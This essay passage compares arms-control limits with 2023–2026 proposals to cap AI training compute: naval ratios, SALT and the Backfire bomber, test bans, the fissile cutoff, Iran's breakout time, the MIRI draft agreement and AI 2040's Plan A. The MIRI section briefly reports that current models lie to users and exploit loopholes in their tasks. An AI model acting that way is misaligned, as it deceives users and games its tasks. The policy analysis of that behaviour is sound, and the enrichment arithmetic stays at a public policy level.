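Whether the treaties favoured Japan depends on what would have happened without them. Japan gained only a little from the 60 percent ratio, since it would have had about 55 percent if it and the United States had finished their ships. It gained more from the ceiling on the United States, which could have built much faster. Katō Tomosaburō told his colleagues that Japan benefited from keeping the stronger powers "tied down" to the ratio. The Fleet Faction won the argument for leaving the treaties in 1934, and while America was slow to rearm, leaving seemed to do Japan little harm.

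In September 1941 a Japanese government paper, quoted by Costlow, warned that American naval strength would surpass Japan's "after next autumn" and that Japan would eventually have to surrender without a fight. This was close to the case in Powell's model in which a state attacks because it expects to decline rapidly. Maurer blames the slow start of Western rearmament for leaving Japan an opening. But the speed of the American programme of 1940, which no treaty limited, also gave Japan a reason to act before that opening closed.

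## Limits on production and testing in the nuclear age

Navies could count one another's battleships from outside the shipyard, but nuclear warheads are small and easy to hide. After 1945, governments therefore tried to limit related things that were easier to count: the plants that make fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a bomb), the missiles and aircraft that deliver warheads, and the tests needed for new designs.

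### Two early limits

In April 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain announced parallel cuts in fissile material production, without a treaty. President Lyndon Johnson said that American plutonium output would fall by 20 percent and enriched uranium output by 40 percent, counting cuts he had already ordered. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors and to make substantially less uranium for weapons over the next several years. Britain was already winding down its military production.

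The United States was far ahead and had more material than it needed, so it gave up little by cutting production. It made the cut and has produced no highly enriched uranium for weapons since. Khrushchev lost power that October. Outsiders could not inspect the Soviet plants, which kept making uranium for weapons until the late 1980s, and it is unclear whether they ever slowed production as promised.

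The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a five-year agreement in May 1972 that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither side could dig new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and each could add submarine launchers only to replace older ones. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), a study by an American air force colonel, explains that the United States accepted the Soviet Union's lead in launchers because the United States led in heavy bombers and in MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets.

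The freeze did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. According to data that the two governments exchanged for the next treaty, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers in November 1978, the same number as in 1972, but 550 of them now held missiles with MIRVs. At three warheads each, those missiles carried 1,650 warheads. The same data show that over the next seven and a half months the Soviet Union fitted MIRVs to 32 more ICBM launchers and 16 more submarine launchers without changing its launcher totals. According to a Reagan-era document from the American Presidency Project, the number of Soviet strategic warheads and bombs had grown fourfold since 1972.

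The United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to the cap on launchers and put their effort into what it did not limit, as navies did with cruisers after 1922. The Soviet Union eventually gained more from this because its missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. Later treaties counted warheads too. New START, the last of them, expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it.

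### The Backfire bomber

SALT II, signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, limited each side to a combined 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The negotiators left out the Tupolev Tu-22M, a supersonic Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire. Instead, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave an assurance about how fast his country would build it.

The Backfire was hard to classify. By American estimates it could just reach the United States without refuelling, if it flew high, made a one-way trip and landed in a third country. The CIA thought its range was much shorter than the Pentagon's intelligence agency did. The Soviet Union had divided its Backfires about equally between the navy and the long-range air force, and American agencies agreed that their main job was to attack ships and targets around the Soviet periphery, especially in Europe. The Joint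 Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted to count the aircraft by what it could do. The State Department and the CIA gave more weight to how the Soviet Union had deployed it.

The Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and heavy bombers, so it already had to scrap 254 to reach the lower ceiling. Counting the 131 Backfire bombers built by July 1979 would have raised that to 385, plus about 30 more for every further year of production. The Americans also had a reason not to count them, because Moscow would have responded by demanding to count American aircraft in Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, cared much more about keeping the American cruise missile free of limits than about counting the Backfire. Brezhnev had also given two American administrations his personal word that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber.

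Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, had tried two other formulas in January 1976. The first would have exempted the 120 Backfires supposedly already built and counted all later ones toward the total. The second would have capped the Soviet Backfire force at 275 until 1982. Moscow rejected both. A later American count from satellite photographs found only about 60 Backfires by mid-1976, half the number in Kissinger's first proposal. It found 223 by mid-1982, so a stock cap of 275 would not have slowed production.

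The final assurance took almost two years to settle. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, first offered a letter in September 1977. He later agreed that production would not rise above the current rate, but Soviet negotiators then declined to confirm what that rate was. At the Vienna summit, Brezhnev read out a promise not to increase it, and President Jimmy Carter asked him to confirm that this meant 30 a year. Gromyko refused to answer. The argument continued into the next day, when Brezhnev gave in and confirmed the figure, calling it "another Soviet concession."

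The Soviet Union also promised in the written statement not to give the Backfire the range to strike the United States, by in-flight refuelling or any other means. The cap on production applied only to the Soviet Union. Carter reserved the right to build a comparable American bomber, but hardly anyone in Washington wanted one. The United States was well ahead in true heavy bombers, with 573 to the Soviet Union's 156.

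#### Counting the aircraft

SALT II provided no inspectors. Each side was to rely on its own satellites and other "national technical means", and Article XV barred both from interfering with the other side's means or deliberately concealing what they were doing (Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT II Text*). This worked well for the Backfire because a single factory, at Kazan, built every one. The CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR*, a secret study from August 1983 that has since been declassified, describes the method. Analysts examined photographs taken between 15 June and 15 July of each year, when the images were clearest. They counted every Backfire at the factory, the two flight-test centres and ten airfields, and took the increase since the previous summer as the year's production.

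| July to July | 1976–77 | 1977–78 | 1978–79 | 1979–80 | 1980–81 | 1981–82 | 1982–83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backfires built | 16 | 31 | 22 | 30 | 31 | 31 | 30 |

The Soviet Union therefore built 122 aircraft in the four years after Brezhnev's promise, two more than the promise allowed. The analysts were highly confident that it built at least 30 every year, and did not believe it built more than 31 in any year. An excess this small could depend on when an aircraft counted as built, which the assurance did not specify. At least six aircraft stood at Kazan without engines in the early summer of 1983.

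Washington nevertheless treated the excess as a breach. In early 1987 President Ronald Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had "evidently" produced slightly more than 30 a year until 1984 (*Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*). He also reported that it had based Backfires in the Arctic, which he considered inconsistent with the promise about range. A list of alleged violations in the Congressional Record gave the rate as 32 to 36, which the photographs do not support. In 1979 Senator Carl Levin had wondered whether 31 or 32 aircraft in a year would justify abandoning the treaty. Because the limit was an exact number, even an excess too small to justify ending the treaty was a violation.

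It is harder to tell whether the cap restrained production. By the American count, the factory had built 22 Backfires in the year before the summit, so a promise to keep to the "present rate" of 30 allowed it to increase output by more than a third. Output then rose to that rate and stayed there. A House of Representatives panel reported that the Soviet Union had significantly expanded its capacity to build the aircraft, which suggests that output might have gone higher without the cap. According to a draft report from the Senate Armed Services Committee, however, the programme would continue under the treaty much as American agencies expected it to without one.

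#### The American critics

Many senators doubted the promise was binding. They had an English text with no Soviet signature, and at Vienna Gromyko had said that American interpretations of Soviet statements did not bind his government. In November 1979 the Foreign Relations Committee proposed making ratification depend on explicit Soviet agreement that the promise was legally binding. The State Department believed it already was, and thought the United States could in any case withdraw if production went over 30.

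Others thought the text was false. It promised not to give the Backfire a range it already had, and every Backfire since the first had carried a probe for refuelling in flight. The House panel added that a promise about how an aircraft will be used in peacetime is worthless once a war starts. This is a good objection to the promise about range, but not to the production cap, which limits how many bombers exist when a war starts. The Joint Chiefs, who had wanted to count the Backfire, called the production limit the most important of the constraints on it. People in Western Europe remarked that "a good Backfire kills Europeans", and the production limit was also the only part of the text that helped them.

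Critics warned that the force would grow to nearly 400 bombers by the time the treaty expired at the end of 1985. Adding 30 a year to the 131 in service in mid-1979 gives about 325, so the critics probably started from too high an estimate of the existing force. The bomber was a minor part of Soviet strength, but it became a symbol for opponents of the treaty, partly because voters could understand it more easily than the rest of the text.

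The Senate never voted on SALT II. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, although Croker reports that Carter already lacked the votes. Both governments said they would comply anyway, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Reagan ended American observance in May 1986, mainly over matters such as the Soviets' second new type of ICBM, when the treaty allowed only one.

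### Tests as a brake on improvement

A limit on testing slows the improvement of a weapon rather than its production. Designers need test flights to make a missile accurate and reliable, and a military that can't test a new missile often enough will hesitate to rely on it. If a design needs 20 flights and a treaty allows five a year, testing the missile takes at least four years, no matter how much the country spends.

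Carter's government proposed an annual quota of this kind in March 1977, as part of a package that would also have cut heavy Soviet missiles and land-based MIRVs. The United States was ahead in accuracy, and it feared that the larger Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos. An equal quota for both sides would have helped preserve the American lead. Moscow rejected the whole package. Croker mostly blames the way it was presented, because the Soviet ambassador had little notice and Carter revealed the details in public, but the terms themselves gave Moscow enough reason to reject it.

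SALT II contained milder rules on testing. Neither side could increase its test and training launchers for long-range missiles by 15 percent or more. This was a loose limit on testing capacity, because a launcher can fire many times. Each side had to give advance notice of certain ICBM launches and could not encode the signals from a test missile if doing so would hide a breach of the treaty. Reagan reported extensive Soviet encoding and called it a violation.

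Limits on nuclear explosions did even less to slow the improvement of weapons. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the signatories tested underground as often as they liked. A 1974 treaty limited the size of each underground test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb, but not the number of tests. This qualitative limit was hard to check because seismologists had to infer the size of an explosion from distant tremors that also depended on the local rock. The Reagan administration said only that the Soviet Union had "likely" broken it.

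A full pause in testing is much easier to observe, but also easy to end. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1985 and resumed in February 1987, soon after announcing that it would. Reagan's report concluded that the Soviets must have kept their test sites ready throughout. The comprehensive test ban of 1996, which would make such a pause permanent, has never entered into force.

### Ending the production of fissile material

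In December 1993 the United Nations General Assembly called by consensus for a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, which would cap the rate of production at zero. The treaty was to be "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable" (quoted in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT*, 2014). The job of negotiating it fell to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 members and can act only if none of them objects.

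The resolution did not mention material that states already had. *Understanding Disarmament No. 1* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that even the usual name, "cut-off treaty", is contentious because it implies that the ban covers only future production. Estimates cited in UNIDIR's *Fissile Materials* (1999) put existing stocks at 250 tonnes of plutonium and 1,700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. If all that uranium were weapons-grade, it would be enough for about 60,000 bombs at 28 kilograms per bomb. States with stocks of this size could keep making warheads for decades after a cutoff.

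Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt therefore wanted the negotiating mandate to include stocks. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), the five long-established nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and India replied that the UN had reached consensus only on future production. Earlier resolutions that included stocks had passed by large majorities, but never unanimously. Gerald Shannon, a Canadian ambassador, found a compromise in March 1995. The mandate in his report, *The Shannon Mandate*, covered only a ban on production, but any delegation could raise the issue of stocks once talks began.

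#### Pakistan's objection

Pakistan agreed in 1998 to start negotiations, a few months after it and India had both tested nuclear weapons, but it later became the main obstacle. It argues that India has more fissile material, so a ban on future production would leave Pakistan permanently behind, according to the EastWest Institute's *Pakistan's Stance on Fissile Material*. Pakistan also objects to India's 2008 exemption from international controls on nuclear exports, which lets India import uranium for its power stations and so use more of its own for weapons. A Pakistani delegate quoted by Aaj TV said that a cutoff without reductions in stocks was "not even a non-proliferation measure", because the major powers could keep making weapons from what they had.

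A cutoff would freeze an unequal position, as Pakistan says, but this harms Pakistan only if it would otherwise catch up. India has the larger economy and nuclear industry, and could probably widen its lead if both countries produced as fast as they could. On that view Pakistan should want a cutoff soon, much as Russia wanted a freeze in 1899. Pakistan has instead added plutonium reactors since 1998, which suggests that it would rather build what it thinks it needs before accepting any limit. It may also doubt that India will ever use its full capacity for weapons.

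Supporters of the cutoff also argue that ending new production is more practical than limiting existing stocks. Inspectors can monitor a closed enrichment plant or reactor, but to verify old stocks they would have to reconstruct decades of secret production. The governments that own the stocks have also refused to negotiate over them. Supporters add that Pakistan need not block the talks, since the Shannon compromise lets it bring up existing stocks once they begin. But Pakistan would have little leverage at that point, because the states with the largest stocks could still refuse to negotiate over them.

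Pakistan is only partly responsible for the deadlock. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty (FMCT) Fact Sheet* (2023) says that Pakistan has blocked discussion every year since 2000, with China's backing. In 2005, however, Pakistan's delegate said his country still supported talks on Shannon's terms (UN Geneva (2005)). According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the United States had by then withdrawn its own support for those terms, and did not reverse its position on verification until 2009. The Conference adopted a programme of work that year but never carried it out.

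As of 2026, there is still no treaty. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have each declared that they no longer make fissile material for weapons, and China is thought to have stopped around 1990, though it has never formally said so. These countries had large stocks when they stopped. India and Pakistan, whose stocks are much smaller, have never made the same commitment.

### Iran and the year to a bomb

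The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), applied to one country that had no nuclear weapons. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, and in return the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted sanctions. The American negotiators' aim was to lengthen Iran's breakout time, meaning the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), they wanted it to be at least a year, and to stay there for a decade or more. A year was the response window they thought other governments would need to detect a breakout and stop it. (Iran would still have had to build the weapon itself, which takes longer.)

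#### How stock and capacity fix the time

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, fuel for power stations about 3 to 5 percent, and a weapon about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas so that the lighter isotope separates out. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. To turn an amount F of uranium with a share f of uranium-235 into an amount P of product with a share p, leaving waste W with a share w, takes

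work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

According to a guide published on Issuu, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, which is about 28 kilograms of uranium metal enriched to 90 percent. Producing that from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Starting from uranium already enriched to 3.67 percent takes only about 1,470, if the waste is no poorer in uranium-235 than natural uranium. A country with enough low-enriched uranium has therefore done nearly three quarters of the work before it starts a breakout.

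Before the agreement, Iran held 7,154 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent and 196 kilograms enriched to nearly 20 percent, by the Washington Institute's figures. The first stock alone was enough for about six bombs. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran was also running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges, its basic type. The agreement cut the stock to 300 kilograms, measured as uranium gas, with none enriched above 3.67 percent. It also left only 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium.

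The table shows what each limit does, if an IR-1 performs 0.9 units of work a year.

| Stock at 3.67 percent | Centrifuges running | Work still needed | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for a bomb, as before the agreement | 10,000 | 1,470 units | 2 months |
| Enough for a bomb | 5,060 | 1,470 units | 4 months |
| 300 kg | 10,000 | 4,460 units | 6 months |
| 300 kg, as in the agreement | 5,060 | 4,460 units | 12 months |

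These simplified calculations come close to the official estimates of two to three months before the agreement and about a year under it. Neither limit alone would have been enough. Negotiators could have kept the time at a year with a different mix of limits, such as more uranium and fewer machines.

Critics thought the true breakout time was shorter than a year. Another Washington Institute paper estimated seven or eight months, based on a statement by the head of Iran's nuclear programme that implied an IR-1 produced about 1.3 units a year. The same assumption reduces the last row of the table to eight months. Alan Kuperman called it "laughable" to suppose that Iran would leave its 14,000 or so spare centrifuges in storage during a breakout. If all of them had started on the first day, breakout would have taken about three months. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive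 deal* replies that installing and balancing thousands of machines takes a long time. The one-year estimate therefore depended partly on how fast Iran could bring its stored centrifuges into use.

Iran was also developing much better centrifuges. Its nuclear chief claimed that one design, the IR-8, could do 24 units of work a year, while an IR-1 did less than 2. If so, about 420 IR-8s would have matched all 5,060 permitted IR-1s. The agreement therefore also restricted research on advanced centrifuges, including how many Iran could test and when.

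#### The expiry dates

The limit of 5,060 centrifuges was to last ten years, while the limit on the stock of enriched uranium and the 3.67 percent cap on enrichment were to last fifteen. After year ten, Iran could gradually install advanced centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* projected that the rules for years 11 to 13 would hold total capacity steady. But the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), which had seen Iran's confidential plan for those years, estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13. With the stock still limited to 300 kilograms, that implies about three times the enrichment capacity of the first decade.

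This was the most damaging criticism of the agreement in Washington. *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal*, from the same institute, points out that the limits on the stock lasted much longer than those on capacity, although a country with enough capacity can quickly rebuild its stock. President Barack Obama had conceded in an April 2015 interview that breakout time would shrink almost to zero by about year 13. Supporters replied that inspections would continue, some of them indefinitely, and that a decade's delay was worth having. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* explains that inspections might not be enough, because if Iran could produce a bomb's worth of uranium faster than inspectors could detect it, it would in effect already have nuclear weapons capability.

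The expiry dates gave opponents a reason to reject the agreement even while Iran complied. President Donald Trump demanded in January 2018 that the limits become permanent, and on 8 May he withdrew the United States and began restoring sanctions. Iran had stayed within the main enrichment limits until then, according to the IAEA, and continued to for another year.

#### After 2018

In May 2019 Iran said it would no longer observe the limit on its stock of enriched uranium, and in July it began to enrich above 3.67 percent. JINSA, which had opposed the agreement, expected in *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019) that the first step alone would shorten breakout time significantly but not precipitously, and that the two together would shorten it faster. By late February 2020 breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months, according to the central estimate in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium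 Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020). The table gives about the same figure for a large stock and the permitted number of machines, though the match is this close partly by luck.

Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. Enriching a bomb's worth from 60 percent to weapons grade takes only about 60 units of work, which even the 5,060 old centrifuges could do in five days. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms at 60 percent, enough for roughly nine bombs. At that point a limit on centrifuges would have barely changed breakout time unless Iran also gave up the stock.

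Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed the main enrichment plants nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In September, Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the agreement to restore UN sanctions, shortly before their right to do so expired. In October, Iran declared that it was no longer bound by any of the agreement's limits. None was in force in 2026, though the cap on centrifuges would have lapsed that January anyway. The strikes wrecked much of Iran's capacity to enrich, but at the end of 2025 inspectors still could not say where the 60 percent uranium was.

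## Proposals to limit the growth of AI, 2023 to 2026

People who want to slow artificial intelligence mostly count **training compute**, much as naval negotiators counted tons. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Training means running large amounts of data through specialised chips for weeks or months, and bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models. The amount of compute used rises so quickly that people in the field measure its growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

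Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps records of AI models, estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.8 × 10²⁵. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4, so training compute grew between the two models by about 0.54 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or about 3.5-fold. The post gave a similar rate of 0.5 OOMs a year, based on Epoch's chart in 2023. If a navy that began building ten ships a year expanded 3.5-fold annually, it would be beginning about 5,000 a year five years later.

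### A ceiling that rises every year

The post proposed that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 OOMs a year, or 58 percent, from 2020 until 2050. It turned this into a ceiling for any single model:

log₁₀ F < 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

F is the training compute in FLOP and Y is the year. The ceiling starts at 10²⁴ in 2022, about the size of the largest training runs at the time, and doubles every 18 months, which is a hundredfold rise each decade. For 2026 the ceiling is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 80 times that much. The ceiling doesn't reach Grok 4's training compute, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, until 13.5 years after the start of 2022, so xAI could not have released the model until mid-2035, ten years later than it did. GPT-4 would have had to wait until March 2029.

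In form, this is a qualitative limit that loosens on a timetable. Developers would have good reason to build right up to it, as navies did under the 10,000-ton rule for cruisers.

The rate came from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI. It matches the growth of training runs before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current boom. The post compares the target to the 2°C limit on global warming, a single number that people can support for different reasons and through different policies. One reader objected that the climate target does not permit a fixed amount of warming per decade. The objection is fair, because the 2°C target limits total warming, while a ceiling that rises until 2050 needs some reason to think that each new level will be safe by the time it arrives. The post argues on economic grounds that society takes five to ten years to adapt to a shock the size of ChatGPT,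 so faster progress brings little extra benefit. That may be true, but it does not address how to control AI.

The post set the starting point at 1 January 2022, more than a year in the past, so that nobody could get a looser limit by delaying negotiations. Japan's rush to finish the *Mutsu* in 1921 shows why that matters. But GPT-4 was already far over the ceiling. A reader complained that every developer without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029, much as Pakistan complains about a ban on new fissile material. Defenders of the target replied that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though some states kept their weapons. Those states, however, could threaten latecomers with embargoes or war, which OpenAI can't do. Read literally, the formula would have forbidden GPT-4 to exist before 2029. This would have treated everyone alike, but it would have forced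 OpenAI to withdraw a model it had just released.

#### Unused chips

Several readers worried about an overhang of the kind AI Impacts looked for in other technologies. If chips improved faster than the ceiling rose, anyone who broke the limit could draw on the unused computing power.

One reader therefore wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. The target meets this condition by doubling every 18 months, but it would close a large gap slowly. If the world's chips could already support a run 100 times the permitted size, and chips then improved only at the pace of Moore's law, the limit would take about 40 years to catch up. If companies also kept buying many more chips each year, it would never catch up. Another reader thought the overhang was worth accepting, because stopping a few defectors might be easier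 than making advanced AI safe on a very short schedule.

#### Measuring ability instead

The ceiling proposed in the post would cover better methods as well as more computing. If an innovation halves the compute needed for a given score, the "footprint" of any model that uses it doubles. This makes the rule much stricter than it looks. If methods improved enough each year to halve the compute needed, a ceiling that rises by 58 percent a year would require developers to cut their actual computing by about 21 percent a year.

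A reader suggested replacing the limit on compute with a cap on the average yearly gain on a basket of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. This would count every source of improvement, including fine-tuning after the main training run. The post's author preferred to keep the limit on compute and use the basket to adjust it, as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The reader then noted that developers would move into new fields where no test existed yet. A more basic difficulty is that a developer knows how much compute a run will use before starting it, but learns the model's scores only afterwards, when a model that breaks the limit already exists. A navy, by contrast, could state a ship's displacement before laying the keel. A developer could also hold a model's scores down on purpose.

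### A fixed ceiling

By late 2025 the best-developed proposal allowed no growth at all. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can show how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

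| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Under 10²² FLOP | Free |

The upper threshold in the MIRI draft is the same as the LessWrong ceiling for 2022. The LessWrong ceiling would be 400 times higher by 2035, while the MIRI threshold would stay the same unless the parties agreed to change it. Several models already exceed the MIRI threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft restricts new training, but people could keep using existing models.

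Scher and colleagues give several reasons for a halt. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a threshold set too high could be fatal, so they set a low one. They also argue that developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. They point out that companies still can't reliably stop current models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks, and they expect harder problems to appear only when the systems are too capable for anyone to recover from a mistake. They add that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from nuclear power.

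A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a better model each year as methods improve, so a fixed threshold does not stop AI from becoming more capable. The draft therefore also restricts research, which the naval treaties never attempted. The agreement also has to bind everyone. The paper estimates that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if America and China both paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. It acknowledges that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up the American lead.

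### Plan A

*AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a scenario by the AI Futures Project that runs from 2026 to 2040. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group had become known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that ended badly. It presents the new scenario as a recommendation. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* was released in the week after July 4, 2026.

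According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the deal begins when each country declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world stops training new models so that governments can negotiate. Hoover and MacDonald suspended naval building for the same reason before the London conference. Training then resumes under what the plan calls total research transparency, which requires leading companies to publish their methods and give others access to their models. *total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research."

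#### The growth cap and the permits

Later in the plan, the participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap growth in their production of robots and computing hardware at fourfold a year, or two doublings. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the notes to an interview with the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the cap as one doubling a year. This may be a mix-up with economic growth, which the notes mention alongside the cap and which comes close to one doubling a year in the scenario.

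The difference is large after a few years:

| Rule | Growth in a year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's fixed threshold | None | None |
| 0.2 OOMs a year | 1.6 times | 10 times |
| One doubling a year | 2 times | 32 times |
| Training compute since GPT-4 | 3.5 times | About 500 times |
| Plan A's cap | 4 times | 1,024 times |

The first two rules apply to a single training run, while Plan A's cap applies to a country's output of chips and robots. Plan A would let hardware grow slightly faster than training compute has grown since GPT-4. The LessWrong post proposed cutting a similar growth rate by more than half. Plan A's cap still limits growth in the scenario, because by then AI systems could otherwise expand industry even faster.

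In 2032 the American limits are 80 million robots and computing hardware equal to five billion H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, five billion H100s would take half a second to do 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's draft would allow for an entire training run.

The plan divides the permitted growth among companies through tradable permits, as some governments do with pollution. A company needs a permit for each additional robot and can buy one from a company that values it less. The plan puts the price at around $200,000 per robot. If the American limit rose from 20 million to 80 million robots in a year and the government sold every new permit at that price, it would take in $12 trillion. That money could cover much of the citizens' dividend that the government has to pay in the scenario, where only 8 percent of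 Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

Robot makers may not be able to grow fast enough to reach such a cap, in which case it would do no harm but wouldn't slow them either. Fourfold annual growth means doubling every six months. Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up* finds that comparable products imply doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for more mature designs. Epoch also estimates that the supply of precision gears limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times current output. To reach 80 million a year, output would have to quadruple every year for about six years.

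#### The later pause

Plan A therefore relies on other measures to slow AI itself. It forbids the rapid feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones, and in the mid-2030s it stops improvement at what it calls "top-expert-dominating AI", roughly the level of the best human experts in almost every field. The number of such systems keeps growing after that, and according to 80,000 Hours, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The plan thus ends with a qualitative limit much like the one on battleships, except that it applies to what a system can do.

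The plan is also meant to get most of the progress before the pause from more chips instead of better methods, because chips are easier to take away. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy hardware built under it, but nobody could erase knowledge of a published method. In comments on the plan's launch, the AI Futures Project says an advantage of publication is that it would discourage companies from paying for research their rivals could copy. But publication also spreads discoveries faster, and by one reader's account, Romeo Dean, a co-author, has conceded that slowing progress in methods will have to depend mostly on regulation.

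A variant called Plan A* reverses this choice. It would restrict the supply of chips heavily and let research on methods continue, though more slowly because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. The commenter who proposed it thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another commenter gave the best argument for it, which is that governments know how to control physical objects such as chips, chip factories and the machines that equip them. He argued that regulators trying to judge whether each new training technique is a forbidden improvement would be slow and easily distracted, and he doubted that they could slow progress by more than half. Mistakes would also be more serious under Plan A, because hardware would be abundant and one overlooked discovery could immediately run on billions of chips.

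### Pacing the frontier

A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

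Admitting evaluators would not by itself slow AI development, but it would help show whether companies were keeping to a limit. To become a growth cap, coordination on pace needs a unit, a starting date and a way to divide the allowance. Companies could limit the size of training runs, the gains in ability from one model to the next, or the share of AI research that AI itself does. The choice of unit can determine whether the cap slows development. For example, a company could meet a limit of one release a year while its internal models improved as fast as ever.

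Kokotajlo has suggested that, as a first step, a single government could require AI companies to use 80 percent of their computing to serve customers and only 20 percent for research. This would immediately slow research at any company that now uses more than a fifth of its computing for it. After that, research computing could grow as fast as the company's total supply of chips. At a growth rate of three and a half times a year, a company whose research share fell from 60 percent to 20 percent would regain its original amount of research computing in less than a year.

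### Growth under a cap, or a halt

The best argument for allowing some growth is that it makes cheating less useful. If a government hid 100,000 chips under Plan A, they would be a tiny fraction of the billions in open use, and the secret project would struggle to keep up with the public ones. Under a halt, the permitted frontier would stay fixed, so even a slow secret project would eventually pass it. One commenter on the plan's launch imagined negotiations dragging on into 2040 while a hidden project improved its methods ten- or a hundredfold and came within a few years of automating AI research. The commenter who favoured physical controls answered that spies would probably find such a project (he put the likelihood above 70 percent) and that most of its chips would wear out in about five years with no way to replace them. His answer weakens the argument when applied to a conventional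 covert project, but not when applied to one that a government started shortly before the halt and could finish quickly.

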